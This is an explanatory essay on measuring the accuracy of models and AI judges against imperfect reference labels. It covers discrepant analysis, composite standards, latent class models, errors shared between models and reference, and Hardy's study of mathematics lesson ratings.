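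In *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) summarise critics' objections that discrepant analysis overestimates accuracy in most situations and uses the new test's results to help determine the reference standard against which researchers then judge that test. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles calculate that the bias usually favours the new test. The FDA calls the method "a more complicated wrong solution".

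The case for discrepant analysis is that the obvious alternative, comparing a new test directly with an imperfect older one, is also biased. Subtil and colleagues prove that when the two tests make independent errors, this comparison makes the new test look worse than it is, so it can't show that a new test is better than the old one. They included discrepant analysis among the methods they compared because it is intuitive and other fields use it, and they report that it is preferable in some scenarios.

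The worked example shows when the defenders are right. If the model and the reference made independent errors, they would share only about 5% of the model's 100 errors, or 5. The model would then score 86% against the original labels and 90.5% after a perfect review of the disagreements, very close to its true 90%. With 30 shared errors, the same review made the score less accurate. The dispute is therefore largely about how many errors the model and the reference share, which can't be determined from the disagreements alone.

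Researchers still use the method, although *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to judge tests without a perfect standard, reports that experts typically advise against it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 discrepant results and then reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%. Of the 62 discrepancies, 34 remained unresolved.

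Part of the remedy is to give the result a more modest name. The FDA reserves "sensitivity" for comparisons with the best available standard and otherwise recommends "positive percent agreement". *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a text on evidence in laboratory medicine, recommends the same terminology. By that rule, the 91% in the worked example should be called the model's agreement with the labels, not its accuracy.

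### Checking some of the agreements

The most direct way to find shared errors is to check cases where the model and the reference label agree. The FDA suggests applying the best available standard to a random sample of the agreements, as well as to all the disagreements.

In the worked example, 30 of the 910 agreements (3.3%) are shared errors. A random sample of 200 would contain six or seven. If the panel finds seven, the estimate is 3.5% of 910, or about 32 shared errors. Removing these lowers the corrected score from 93% to 89.8%, close to the true 90%.

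The estimate is rough, because seven errors in 200 are compatible with an error rate from about 1.7% to 7%. The model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 86.6% to 91.4%. That range still includes the true accuracy and excludes the 93% estimated from the review of disagreements.

The sample must also be random. The control items for TACRED and the medical exams were all easy, so they can't supply such an estimate.

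Without such a sample, researchers can still calculate a range for the model's accuracy if they know roughly how often the reference is wrong. If the model agrees with the reference on 91% of items and the reference is wrong on 5%, the model's accuracy is between 86% (if it repeats all of the reference's errors) and 96% (if it repeats none). *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates such ranges for antigen tests judged against laboratory PCR tests, and narrows them by assuming that the two tests share mistakes only on infected people.

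An outside estimate of a test's accuracy can also miss the errors that are hardest to detect. One estimate of the PCR test's sensitivity, 90.3%, comes from patients who first tested negative and then positive within the incubation period. The calculation would have left out any infected patient who kept testing negative.

Another remedy is a composite standard, which combines two or more imperfect references by a fixed rule. Under an "and" rule, a condition counts as present only if all the references are positive, which gives fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Under an "or" rule, any positive reference is enough, which has the opposite effect. For labels, a team might combine the original label with a second label from new annotators. The FDA advises defining a composite standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

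Subtil and colleagues show that composites have their own bias. If all the tests make independent errors, both rules make the new test look worse than it is, except in a few special cases. If the new test shares errors with one of the references, it can look either better or worse than it is.

The rule for combining judgments can also affect which model ranks first. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, had several people mark the same images, including aerial pictures of fissures and medical pictures of blood vessels. They combined the markings in different ways and tested several detection programs against each result. The programs' ranking depended heavily on how the markings were combined. Majority voting kept mainly the obvious features, so it overstated the programs' performance.

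Something similar can happen when a panel discards items it can't agree on. The 56 flagged words removed from the word-sense test after the lexicographers' review were probably among its hardest, though some were simply faulty.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Latent class models are meant to estimate each rater's accuracy without a trusted standard. They treat the true label as unknown and infer the accuracies that would produce the observed pattern of agreement.

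A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose two raters have accuracies a and b, the same for both labels, and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With three raters there are three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies. Write A₁₂ for the agreement between raters 1 and 2, and so on. The first rater's accuracy, a₁, then follows from

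(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose a reference is 95% accurate and two models are each 90% accurate. If all errors are independent, the reference agrees with each model on 86% of items, and the models agree with each other on 82%. Without anyone checking a label, the formula gives 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81 for the reference. The square root is 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%.

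Now suppose the two models share 80 of their 100 errors and nothing else changes. They then agree with each other on 96% of items.

| | True accuracy | Estimate when errors are independent | Estimate when the models share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95% | 95% | 87.5% |
| First model | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Second model | 90% | 90% | 98% |

The calculation uses agreement between the models as a sign of accuracy, so it ranks the reference last even though the reference is the most accurate of the three. Adding more models that make the same errors would make this ranking harder to correct, since they would outnumber the reference.

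The best-known version for labelling, by Dawid and Skene (1979), lets each rater have different error rates for different true labels. It guesses the true labels, estimates the raters' error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the results settle. It still assumes that raters' errors are independent for a given true label. Later versions relax this assumption, but Subtil and colleagues point out that different assumptions about shared errors can fit the data equally well and give different accuracy estimates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results under several models.

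Land and Bikel's comparison included GLAD, a related method that estimates each rater's ability and each item's difficulty together. According to their AI judge, 81.5% of the 200 labels GLAD ranked as most suspect were wrong, compared with 91.5% when they simply counted misses by the ten strongest models.

### Errors that models share

The independence assumption fits language models poorly. On MMStar, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict. Land and Bikel removed models until no pair's results had a correlation of 0.8 or more, but the most correlated remaining pair was still at 0.78. Some of this correlation arises because all models do better on easy items, so it doesn't directly measure shared misconceptions.

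Shared errors are a particular problem when models also made the labels. *Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations* (2026) reports that asking a language model to check its own labels often fails, because the model tends to be confidently wrong exactly where the errors are. This is close to the worst case for flagging, since Nahum and colleagues' best flags came from models confidently disagreeing with a label, and a model that repeats its own mistake will confidently agree with the wrong label.

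The paper's remedy, SAGE, shows the AI judge a few similar examples before it scores each label. The researchers prove that such examples raise the scores of correct labels and lower those of wrong ones. They also found that SAGE consistently improved error detection on text generation, image captioning and classification. Its benefit presumably depends on the examples. If the model has mislabelled a whole group of similar items in the same way, the examples may support the mistake.

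Shared errors also help explain why correcting labels rarely changes the order of models. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two medical tests judged against an imperfect reference. The bias in the estimated difference between the tests was fairly small in a realistic setting, and became large only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not.

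In the worked example, a second model that is also 90% accurate but shares only 5 errors with the reference would score 86%, while the first scores 91%, even though the two are equally good. A perfect review of each model's disagreements with the reference would raise the first to 93% and the second to 90.5%, which halves the gap but doesn't close it. DeBERTa-v3 resembles the first model. It had learned from the old factual-consistency labels and lost its high rank after they were corrected. Models that share about the same number of errors with the reference will keep their order even if all their scores are wrong.

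### Judges tested on the labels they later reject

Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Suppose the judge agrees with the labels on 90% of items, and the developers accept it. They then run it on the same kind of data and conclude that many of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. But they relied on human labels to approve the judge, and they counted disagreements as its mistakes. They can't justify treating the disagreements as labeling errors now unless someone has other evidence about the disputed labels.

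An AI judge's verdicts on unflagged items can't establish that those labels are correct. GPT-5.4 found fault with only 3% of the labels that Land and Bikel had not flagged. But strong models tend to match most of the unflagged labels, so GPT-5.4 would usually accept them whether or not they were right. Land and Bikel's manual check supports many of the verdicts on flagged items, but no comparable check supports the 3% figure.

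*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows that agreement with human labels can be misleading when those labels are unreliable. The labels are ratings of mathematics lessons from about 300 U.S. fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. The 63 raters had a background in mathematics, passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they agreed only weakly about the same lessons.

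Hardy compared them with small models trained on the ratings and lesson transcripts, and with GPT models that an earlier study had given only instructions. The first two columns of figures show how well the ratings correlate with those of a randomly chosen human rater. The last two show roughly how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between teachers and would persist with another lesson or rater.

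| Aspect of teaching | Correlation, people | Correlation, trained models | Due to the teacher, people | Due to the teacher, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Response to students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

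The trained models beat the human raters on every aspect when judged by correlation, the standard measure. But none of the variation in the models' ratings of explanations reflected a lasting difference between teachers. Hardy suggests that the models had learned patterns of speech that go with high ratings but have little to do with how well a teacher explains. The correlations made the models look excellent and did not show that the labels were also poor.

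The GPT models' correlations with people were only 0.04 to 0.12. Noisy labels lower any correlation, so Hardy corrected for the noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two raters' reliabilities. For example, a correlation of 0.10 between raters with reliabilities of 0.15 and 0.10 becomes 0.10 / √0.015, or about 0.8. The GPT models' correlations stayed low even after this correction, which suggests that the models were measuring something else. However, when reliabilities are this close to zero, a small error in them greatly changes the corrected correlation.

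Hardy also estimated how adding models would affect the dependability of human observers' ratings. Adding a group of three trained models to two observed lessons would make ratings about as dependable as having two people observe five lessons each. Adding the GPT models would make the human ratings less dependable. A team could similarly estimate whether an AI judge would make its review panel more dependable before trusting the judge's vote.

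These methods separate consistent ratings from random ones, but they count a bias that all the raters share as consistency. Hardy acknowledges that a model trained on biased raters' ratings would reproduce their bias. The trained models did show a bias against Black teachers on one rating task, and the bias in the GPT models was more severe. The comparison also used an earlier generation of GPT models, so it is weak evidence of how well current ones would rate a lesson.

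### Evidence that doesn't depend on the labels

Someone has to provide evidence that neither the labels nor the models have influenced. *EduPanel* partly does this. A researcher set its official scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments, so the AI could have influenced the scores used to judge it. *EduPanel* therefore also compares the AI with an average of the twelve experts' blind scores, leaving out the highest and lowest for each rating. If the AI did much better against the official scores than against this average, its comments might be the reason.

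The AI does not influence an average of blind scores, but the average can still contain mistakes that most experts make. A stronger check, where one exists, is more useful than additional votes. A biologist's field record can identify a snake, and multiplying two factors can show that a number isn't prime. For the lesson ratings, one could look at how much the teachers' students later learned, although that depends on many things besides the teacher.

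Planted errors are a partial substitute when no such check exists. A team takes items whose labels it has confirmed, changes some of the labels to wrong answers, and counts how many of these its flags catch and how many of those the panel then rejects. This measures flag recall without using a model to judge which labels are wrong. The measured recall will probably be too high, because randomly chosen wrong answers are easier to spot than the mistakes people make. Using wrong answers that both people and models have given would make the test harder and more realistic.
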